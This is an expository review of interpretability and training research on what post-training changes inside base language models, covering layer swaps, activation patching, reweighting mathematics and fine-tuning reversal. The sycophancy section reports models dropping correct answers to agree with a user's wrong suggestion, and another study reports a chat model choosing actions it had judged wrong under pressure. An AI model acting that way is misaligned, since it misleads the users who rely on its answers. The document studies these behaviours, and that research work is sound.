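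On identical plain prompts, the post-trained model had a lower $d'$ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95 percent interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For example, Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. The average change was similar across three wordings of the prompt (−0.29), but $d'$ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

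The decline is mostly in the models' graded preferences, because their answers hardly varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

A fixed bonus for "human" or "AI" cannot explain a change in $d'$, but a bonus that depends on writing style might. On the chat messages, most post-trained models were more likely to answer "AI" when the text had long words, many nouns or low readability, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the human ones. The override reading therefore remains possible if it includes a rule such as "favour 'AI' when the text is formal". The unused information was fairly simple, since classifiers that only counted words separated the texts at least as well as the probes did.

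### Judging negated statements

The negation task used 748 pairs of true and false statements about cities and countries. The table shows $d'$, which cannot exceed 4.54 with this many pairs.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
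| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models, while two base models already answered perfectly. The results for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because those models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about 20 to 25 percent.

A simple edit to the base model's output could not have produced this improvement, because the model's preference between "True" and "False" does not contain enough information about which statements are true. For example, reversing that preference whenever a statement contains "not" would change the sign of $d'$. Apertus would improve from −0.88 to only 0.88, and OLMo 2 would fall from 0.80 to −0.80.

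However, the perfect probe scores may overstate what the base models had computed. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city and country match and learning from its training labels to reverse the result. The base models could therefore represent whether the two match without having combined that with the negation.

Another of Laubrock's results suggests that this combination was incomplete. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", tended to rank false negated statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43, respectively). After supervised fine-tuning, $d'$ rose to +0.69 and +3.05. Post-training may therefore have added a small step of computation as well as a better readout. This would fit the deliberation reading only if the step happened in the late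 layers.

### Where the changes occur

To find the layers responsible, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, trying many boundaries between them. Zhou exchanged late layers in the same way, but with a fixed boundary. Laubrock used OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, and compared each base model with its version after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the change had happened by that stage.

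The early layers mattered most for authorship. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. Combining the base model's first 8 layers with the fine-tuned model's other 24 gave a $d'$ of 0.59, while the reverse combination gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full decline.

The −0.50 is the overshoot mentioned earlier as a weakness of hybrids. The result was also less clear on the chat messages, where the first 8 fine-tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

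For negated statements, the middle layers mattered most. Joining the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model to the base model's remaining 20 produced the whole improvement, while using only the first 8 produced part of it. The base model's late layers could therefore answer correctly when given a better state from the earlier layers, so the improvement did not require added computation or an override there.

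Laubrock then patched states at particular positions in the prompt. Information about a text can reach the answer through the positions after it, such as the question and the word "Answer:", or directly, when the final position attends to the text. Patching the text positions should transfer the change from post-training if it altered how the model represents the text, while the later positions should matter more if it altered how the model uses the text.

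In the authorship experiment, patching the fine-tuned model's layer-16 states into the Apertus base model at the text positions left $d'$ at 0.43. Patching the positions after the text lowered it to −0.42, a drop larger than the full difference between the two models. In both Apertus and OLMo 2, only the positions after the text transferred the change from layer 14 onward. In earlier layers, the text positions also carried part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

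The improvement on negated statements had also reached the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network, but it did not always start at those positions. In OLMo 2, the statement's own positions transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12 and none from layer 20 onward. In Apertus, the statement's own positions transferred no more than 23 percent at any layer, while the positions after the statement transferred 96 percent at layer 10.

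The OLMo 2 pattern remained when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed the representation this model forms of the statement before reading the question. "Readout" is too narrow a description of that change. Because a patched state contains everything accumulated at its position in earlier layers, the experiment shows where the difference is at each layer but not which computation produced it.

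### How training data affects the readout

The examples in the training data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

To test this explanation, Laubrock used LoRA to fine-tune the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 authorship judgments about German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the $d'$ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

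| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on about 2,000 correct examples was enough to make the model's answers much better on news and textbook summaries, but it made answers on chat messages worse. Probe results at the text positions changed little, which suggests that training mainly changed how the model used information it already represented.

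A further test supports this explanation. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news articles, then used it to score the chat messages. The probe tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, because signs of AI authorship in news can be signs of human authorship in chat. The fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with only 0.04 when the model was fine-tuned on random labels. Word-based classifiers trained on the same news articles predicted the fine-tuned model's answers less well than the probe did.

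Training appears to have connected the answer to a feature the base model already represented. This resembles an override because one simple feature determines which answer to favour, but the edit requires access to the model's internal state, so changing only the base model's output would not be enough.

The experiment does not explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone left the judgments close to the base model's. OLMo 2's official supervised fine-tuning, which used all the conversations and updated every weight, lowered $d'$ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

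A behavioural study also suggests that the training recipe affects whether a model acts on its own judgement of what is right. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which action was right in a situation, then separately asked them to choose an action as the person involved. Under pressure, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B sometimes chose actions it had judged wrong. The study did not detect this gap in Tülu 3, which has the same base model, and did not examine where in the network the difference arises.

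### Moral framing and late layers

Late layers play a larger part in how a model responds to moral framing. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote a sympathetic and a condemning description of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They compared how strongly the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B favoured "Yes" over "No" when judging the action.

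In the chat model, the sympathetic framing raised "Yes" relative to "No" by an average of 12.18 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by nearly 200,000. In the base model, the difference was only 0.04 logits and not significant. Yet a probe distinguished the two framings with 92 percent accuracy in the base model and 97 percent in the chat model.

To see how framing affected the verdict, the study measured the cosine between two directions in the residual stream. One was the average difference between the sympathetic and condemning states, and the other was the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Yes" and "No". A cosine of 0 means that moving along one direction has no direct effect on position along the other. At layer 25 of 34, the cosine was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the chat model.

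Patching suggested that the chat model's final position already carried much of the framing signal at layer 20. Replacing its state there with the state from the other framing recovered 52 or 89 percent of the difference in verdict, depending on which framing supplied the state. Ten attention heads (parts of an attention layer that read from earlier positions in parallel) around layers 23 to 25 then helped turn this signal into a preference for "Yes" or "No". Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced the shift in verdict from 12.18 to 5.04 logits, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

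These results are consistent with the override reading. The conversion happens in the late layers, and the signal is compact. When Konrad and colleagues removed four directions from the state at layer 25, the difference between framings shrank by 99 percent. A rule that favours "Yes" when an internal signal marks an account as sympathetic could explain much of this behaviour. Such a rule would still have to depend on the internal state, because framing had almost no effect on the base model's answers.

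The probe's accuracy was at least 85 percent at every layer, so it may have been detecting emotional wording rather than a moral judgment made by the base model. The comparison with a base model also covers only one pair of models.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning barely changed how the effects of moral content were divided among attention heads. The total effect fell by 48 percent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but rose by 20 percent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These changes look more like stronger or weaker existing connections than new computation.

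### Signals from a user's opinion

Post-training can also strengthen an early signal and leave the later mechanism for choosing an answer almost unchanged. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong option. They patched states from a prompt without the suggestion into one with it.

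In the chat model, the user's opinion began to affect the final token position around layer 12, and the model selected an answer in layers 17 and later. A few early attention heads carried much of the opinion signal. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential heads reduced agreement with the user's wrong suggestion from 100 percent of the selected examples to 13.5 percent.

These early heads seem to encode which option the user chose, but not the answer itself. When the experimenters copied the early heads' output to an unrelated question, the probability of the original wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the later heads' output. The later heads must therefore combine this signal with the options in the current prompt.

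The base model already had most of this mechanism. The base and chat models shared seven of their ten most influential early heads and nine of their ten most influential late heads. On a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the original preference, the average effect of the late heads was almost the same in both models (0.118 in the base model and 0.117 in the chat model). The average effect of the early heads rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the chat model.

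This comparison may exaggerate the change, because it uses the ten early heads with the largest effects in the chat model. Across all early heads, effects in the chat model were about a third larger than in the base model, according to the slope of a fitted line. The two models also received different prompt formats.

The result is evidence against both added computation and reweighting in the late layers, because the answer-selecting heads there hardly changed. But it is consistent with a simple override earlier in the network, where post-training makes the model give more weight to a user's opinion. This could lead the model to choose the wrong option without any additional reasoning.

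### Changes at output positions and template tokens

Some effects of post-training are easier to find by comparing token positions than by comparing layers. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no judgments about grammar, stereotypes, reasoning, general knowledge and people's beliefs. They used probes to measure relevant information at the tokens of each example and at the tokens of the model's answer.

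Instruction tuning greatly increased the information at the answer tokens but hardly changed it at the example tokens. Across models, tasks and prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 with information at the answer tokens and −0.15 with information at the example tokens. Some of the stronger correlation may exist only because the answer tokens include the word the model chose.

The study also blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it only from the example tokens lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while blocking it from all later tokens lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66 percent to about 8 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, which suggests that the model often stopped answering "yes" or "no" and that the larger drop partly reflects the answer format. The results support a change in how models use their input, but they do not place that change in the late layers.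 Information at the answer tokens peaked around layer 17.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder describes the internal states of two models using one shared set of features. Some features represented requests for harmful instructions, questions about the model's own feelings, and false statements by the user. About 40 percent of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly at the template tokens, which lie between the user's request and the model's response.

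Minder and colleagues then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the base model's middle-layer states, but used the chat model's own states at the template tokens. The resulting predictions differed from the chat model's by a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens. Replacing the states at only the template tokens brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model, or slightly closer. On the early tokens, adding those features closed about half of the gap left by using only base-model states.

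These features could be the first part of a two-part override, in which an early signal such as "the user has said something false" triggers a simple change in the response. But detecting a false statement may itself take several steps, which would have to finish by the middle layer for the crosscoder to find the result there. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that became active in new situations.

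## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the mathematics of reweighting

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a base model already has is older than the experiments on layers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The override reading is a similar claim about what happens inside the model. The hypothesis includes no claim about layers, and most of the evidence for it comes from final outputs.

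### A thousand examples

If post-training only teaches a format, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and wrote most of the others themselves.

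People then compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated its response as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a version of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

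These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and they measure which response people prefer, so a fluent wrong answer can do well. LIMA also did worse where a consistent policy mattered more than good style. Its training set included 13 examples of declining a harmful request, but it responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Comparing base and chat models token by token

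*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* looked for the tokens that post-training changes. A chat model responded to 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and the base model ranked each of those tokens given the text before it. The paper called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the chat model's token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

On average, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were either unshifted or marginal. About 5 to 8 percent were shifted, depending on the pair of models. Many of the shifted tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", set the tone or structure of a response. Others, such as "sorry" and "cannot", belonged to refusals. In one response about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were at unshifted positions. The differences were largest at the start of a response and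 shrank as it went on.

The same paper also describes an attempt to get this behaviour from base models without further training. Given a fixed prompt with instructions and three example responses, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or exceeded their post-trained versions in the paper's evaluation.

An important limitation of the token comparison is that the base model always continues the chat model's text. If the 22.3 percent of positions where the top choices differ were spread evenly, a base model writing on its own would first depart from the chat model's response after about four tokens. Later agreement shows that the base model can continue a well-planned response, but not that it would have produced the plan. Ranks also don't indicate probabilities, since a token ranked third could have a probability of 0.2 or 0.002.

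### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

The models in that study date from 2023. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with SimpleRL and DAPO. On the trained models' own responses to competition mathematics problems, the base and trained models' next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

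The team then tested whether the remaining positions account for the gain in accuracy. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set threshold, the trained model chose the next token. The table includes only the cases where the trained model's choice differed from the base model's.

| Training method | Test | Share of tokens changed | Changes per response | Base accuracy | Accuracy with changes |
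|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 6.5% | 230 | 5.0% | over 33% |

In each case, these changes recovered roughly the full benefit of training. In the reverse test, when the base model chose about 29 tokens in each of the SimpleRL model's responses, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.5 percent to the base model's level.

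The trained models also rarely chose tokens that were unlikely under the base model. At positions where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80 percent of cases for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. This looks like reweighting, but a fixed list of favoured words would not reproduce it, because the same word could appear at one of these positions in one context but not in another. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at these positions, although most of its occurrences were elsewhere.

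The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of the computation needed to choose them. If a chess master corrected only 5 percent of a beginner's moves, choosing those corrections would still take a master's skill. In the experiment, the trained model had to run at every position to determine where to intervene and which token to use.

This sparsity is not a general property of post-training either. When the team fine-tuned the same base model with supervised learning, there were more changes, and they were spread through the whole response.

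### Reweighting whole responses

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why reweighting can be difficult. A common method rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing the complete response $y$ to some prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. The aim is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

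$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the base model. In practice, the starting point is often a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but the derivation is the same.

The derivation, which appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), takes two steps. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

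$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one. Dividing by its total, $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the optimum is where the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal model is therefore the base model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalised.

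Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with $\beta = 0.2$. Since $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148$, every correct response becomes about 148 times more likely, relative to every wrong one, than before. The probabilities of the correct responses relative to each other stay the same.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this result to explain why training can change behaviour suddenly. With the numbers above, a correct response that was 100 times rarer than a wrong one becomes about 1.5 times as common, while one that was 10,000 times rarer is still about 67 times rarer. Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that makes behaviours more likely when the base model could already produce them within a realistic number of attempts. They use "creation" for training that lets the model produce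 new behaviours within such a number.

They also describe supervised fine-tuning as reweighting, where each response's factor is its probability in the training examples divided by its probability under the base model. This is correct but uninformative, because almost any change can be described by some set of factors. The result for reinforcement learning is more useful because it specifies the factor in advance. However, it describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. DAPO uses no KL penalty, so the formula does not directly describe a model trained with it.

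### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, so it needs a factor for each token. Let $s$ be the prompt and the response so far, and let $a$ be a possible next token. To find the optimal probability of $a$, we add up $\pi^*$ over all responses that begin with $s$ followed by $a$, then divide by the total for all responses that begin with $s$. The base model's probability of reaching $s$ cancels, which leaves

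$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = p_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{W(s,a)}{W(s)}, \qquad W(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

$W(s,a)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over everything the base model might write after choosing $a$. $W(s)$ is the same average before that choice, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying a token's probability by $W(s,a)$ adds $\ln W(s,a)$ to its logit. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent result, in which each token's optimal logit reflects the total reward that can still follow, minus the KL penalty.

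When the reward is either 0 or 1, the factor depends only on the base model's chance of success after each token. If that chance is $q(s,a)$, then

$$W(s,a) = 1 + q(s,a)\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) call a similar quantity "future alignment potential" in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. It is the probability that the model's response will be acceptable, given the next token.

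Suppose a response can begin with token A or token B. The base model usually starts with A, but B leads to a correct answer much more often. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, and $\beta$ is again 0.2.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Success rate after this token | 20% | 90% |
| Factor $W$ | 30.5 | 133.7 |
| Probability times factor | 27.4 | 13.4 |
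| Optimal probability | 0.67 | 0.33 |

B becomes more than three times as likely as before, but the optimal model still prefers A. The base model chooses A so often that most of its correct responses begin with A. Out of every 100 responses, 18 begin with A and are correct, while 9 begin with B and are correct. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal probabilities approach two thirds for A and one third for B, matching their shares of the correct responses.

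This fits *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Near this limit, the trained model is the base model conditioned on its response succeeding. In the example, the overall success rate rises from 27 to 98 percent, and much of the gain comes from better choices after A.

### Looking ahead to find the right factor

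Applying the factor to a token is easy, but finding it requires predicting how often the base model would succeed after that token. An exact calculation would cover every possible continuation. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average for a whole prompt from eight base-model answers. A trained model has no such samples when it chooses a token, so its layers must approximate the factors in a single forward pass.

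This is easy for some behaviours. If the reward is for declining harmful requests, nearly all responses that begin with "Sorry" succeed and nearly all that begin with "Sure" fail. With $\beta = 0.2$, the right edit adds about 5 logits to "Sorry" whenever a request is harmful, which is the kind of simple factor the override reading requires.

In the pastry problem, suppose the model has written the three amounts and is about to write the first digit of their total. If the base model would succeed 95 percent of the time after writing 6 and never after writing 8, the right edit again adds about 5 logits, this time to 6. But finding the right digit for each new set of prices amounts to doing the sum. Both edits follow from the same formula, so we can't infer from the fact that a trained model reweights its base model whether its late layers apply a simple rule or perform a calculation.

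*Q♯* (2025) leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate future reward, which guides the base model's choice of tokens. A second network with 1 billion parameters could improve a base model with 70 billion. The method only reweights the base model's predictions, but it uses an entire neural network to compute the factors. The difference in size also suggests that judging possible next steps can take a much smaller network than producing them.

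Reweighting may require looking ahead even without an external reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raises the probability of every whole response to a power and renormalises, which favours responses that were already likely. Lowering the sampling temperature applies the same operation to one token at a time, but gives different results. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a base model that begins with a guess 60 percent of the time and a plan 40 percent. Applying a power of 4 token by token raises the share of guesses to 84 percent.

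Now suppose the plan has only one possible continuation, while the guess has four equally likely ones. The response with a plan has a probability of 0.4, and each response with a guess has 0.15. Raising these to the fourth power gives the plan 93 percent of the total. The token-by-token version gives a different result because it doesn't account for what comes after the first choice.

Models represent some information about their chances of success before the late layers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the internal states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken after each model had read a question but before it wrote anything. The probes could predict whether the answer would be correct, and their accuracy stopped improving in the intermediate layers, but they generalised poorly to mathematics. The signal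 may also be harder to read when models write out long reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.76.

These probes predict success on a question as a whole, which corresponds to $W(s)$. $W(s)$ is the same for every possible next token, so it cannot affect which one the model chooses. To choose a token, the model has to compare $W(s,a)$ across the options, and a model could represent how hard a question is without representing which first step is best.

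### How performance grows with training data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ kept growing with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

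$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

For example, if $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The trend must eventually end because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but it continued through the largest training sets in the study, which had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes of Llama 3 models into types. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more data.

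Another experiment challenges LIMA's evaluation method. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 percent of new math problems, while the math-trained model solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's response in 84.4 percent of cases and the math-trained model's in only 0.24 percent. A model can therefore win preference comparisons by writing in the style of an assistant, even when its answers are worse.

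The study also tested the models on 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. Before either model had learned about these events, a version trained on multi-step questions answered 32 percent of direct questions correctly, while the base model answered 8 percent correctly. Raghavendra and colleagues report that this training also helped the model use the new facts after learning them. But its higher score beforehand suggests that some of the advantage came from better use of information it already had.

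Continued growth is evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for every task. It is weaker evidence about what the training changed, because a model might need thousands of examples either to learn a new calculation or to learn when to use one it already had.

### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target level of performance. A few examples may produce most of the improvement even if the last few percentage points require far more information. Their measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target.

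They built programs from training examples, LoRA weights and prompts. A program's length includes this material, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. They tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 on grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following.

Very short programs produced large gains. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. For translation, a program of fewer than 4,000 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

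Reaching a base model's best score could take much more. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its plateau in mathematics, but SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion (6.2 gigabytes). That is close to the size of a complete new model, since storing SmolLM3's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each would take about 48 billion bits. The researchers might not have found the shortest program.

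Post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach performance that the base model could already achieve. For the post-trained models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's scores above the best the researchers could get from the base model, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent in instruction following. Since both models' post-training data included training data for these two tests, the reduction in program length may be smaller for tasks that post-training did not cover.

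These results are compatible with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The first kilobyte can improve the score a lot, while later gains take more and more kilobytes. So whether the hypothesis is true depends on the score one has in mind.

### What few bits and few changed tokens imply about depth

Many of the shortest programs are prompts, which enter the model before its first layer. So the smallest effective edits, measured in bits, are among the furthest from the output.

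Chen and colleagues made the opposite kind of edit to Llama 2. They changed many numbers in the unembedding matrix, which has no layers after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school math problems and the percentage of truthful, informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and test | Base model | With the edited output layer | Chat model |
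|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13B, mathematics | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23 | 55 | 71 |

The edit also eliminated unsafe and toxic responses in the paper's tests, as full post-training did. It brought the base model's predictions very close to the chat model's for about the first ten tokens of a response, but less close after that. The results support the override reading for safety in these models, but leave about 42 percent of the average gain in mathematics unexplained.

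Some of the gain in mathematics that the edit recovered probably came from additional computation by the base model. With the new output layer, the model began the pastry problem with "To find" and wrote out each step. It calculated all three amounts correctly but gave the total as 894 instead of 694. The base model on its own had just added the prices per dozen. Changing a few words of style led the model to write out more steps.

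Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B and found that it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not always the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed attention weights and internal representations most in the final layers. But when they trained LoRA weights only in the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B, the model solved 37.5 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 28 percent for standard LoRA across all layers.

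The number of shifted tokens is no better a guide to which layers post-training changed, because both models use all their layers to predict every token, whether or not they agree on it.

A short program doesn't rule out new computation either, because algorithms can be short. A few dozen bytes of ordinary code can add three numbers, although teaching a neural network to do so may take more. If 151 kilobytes are enough to adapt a model to reach that score, post-training did not have to supply many facts. It could still have supplied a short new procedure, and the program's length would not show which layers carry that procedure out.

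## Undoing fine-tuning, and what it leaves in place

Another way to find out what fine-tuning did to a model is to try to undo it. According to the reversal argument, if an ability or behaviour disappears during fine-tuning but returns after very little further training, fine-tuning probably hid it rather than removing it. In 2025, for example, one researcher retrained an open-weight reasoning model until it continued ordinary text much as a base model does.

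Quick recovery after fine-tuning is evidence that a model kept an ability only if a similar model that never had the ability would take much longer to learn it. Suppose a model stops writing French after fine-tuning on English, then starts again after 50 steps of retraining. If a similar model that never knew French needs 5,000 steps to learn it, the first model must have kept most of what it needs. If the other model needs only 60 steps, the quick recovery is almost no evidence that the first model kept anything.

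### Counting one letter by counting another

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using tasks simple enough that they knew what the model had learned. They trained a small transformer (six layers, about 3 million parameters) on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Each prompt specified a task, such as counting how often "a" occurs in the last 40 positions. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting prompts were for "a" and the rest were for "b".

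They then fine-tuned the model to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. On a string without this pattern, such as one with 7 "a"s and 12 "b"s, a model that counts "b" answers 12, while a model that uses the shortcut answers 8. Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining tended to learn the shortcut.

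Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there. Linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's internal states. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a"s again and perform worse on its new task. The wrapper's components were often in the second half of the network.

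The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned models to count "a". For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had learned to count "b" but never "a".

| Model before retraining | Steps until it counted "a" correctly |
|---|---|
| Had often counted both letters in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 |
| Had rarely counted "b" in pretraining, and learned the wrapper | About 3,000 |
| Had never counted "a" | About 4,500 |

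The model that had never counted "a" also needed a higher learning rate to learn to do so. Still, in the case that gave the wrapper its name, the advantage of having counted "a" before is modest, at 3,000 steps against 4,500. Models that could already count "b", and so had little need for a wrapper, recovered fastest. The probes and the deleted neurons are therefore better evidence for the wrapper than the speed of recovery is.

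Even this wrapper does a small calculation. It has to favour 8 when the model counts 7 occurrences of "a" and 12 when the model counts 11, which a fixed bonus for certain answers could not reproduce. It still resembles an override, because someone could write down the rule "add one" in advance.

The ability also survived an attempt to remove it. Jain and colleagues trained some models to give the number of "b" when prompted for the number of "a". These models relearned the correct answer about as quickly as the other models had, and faster than models that had never learned it.

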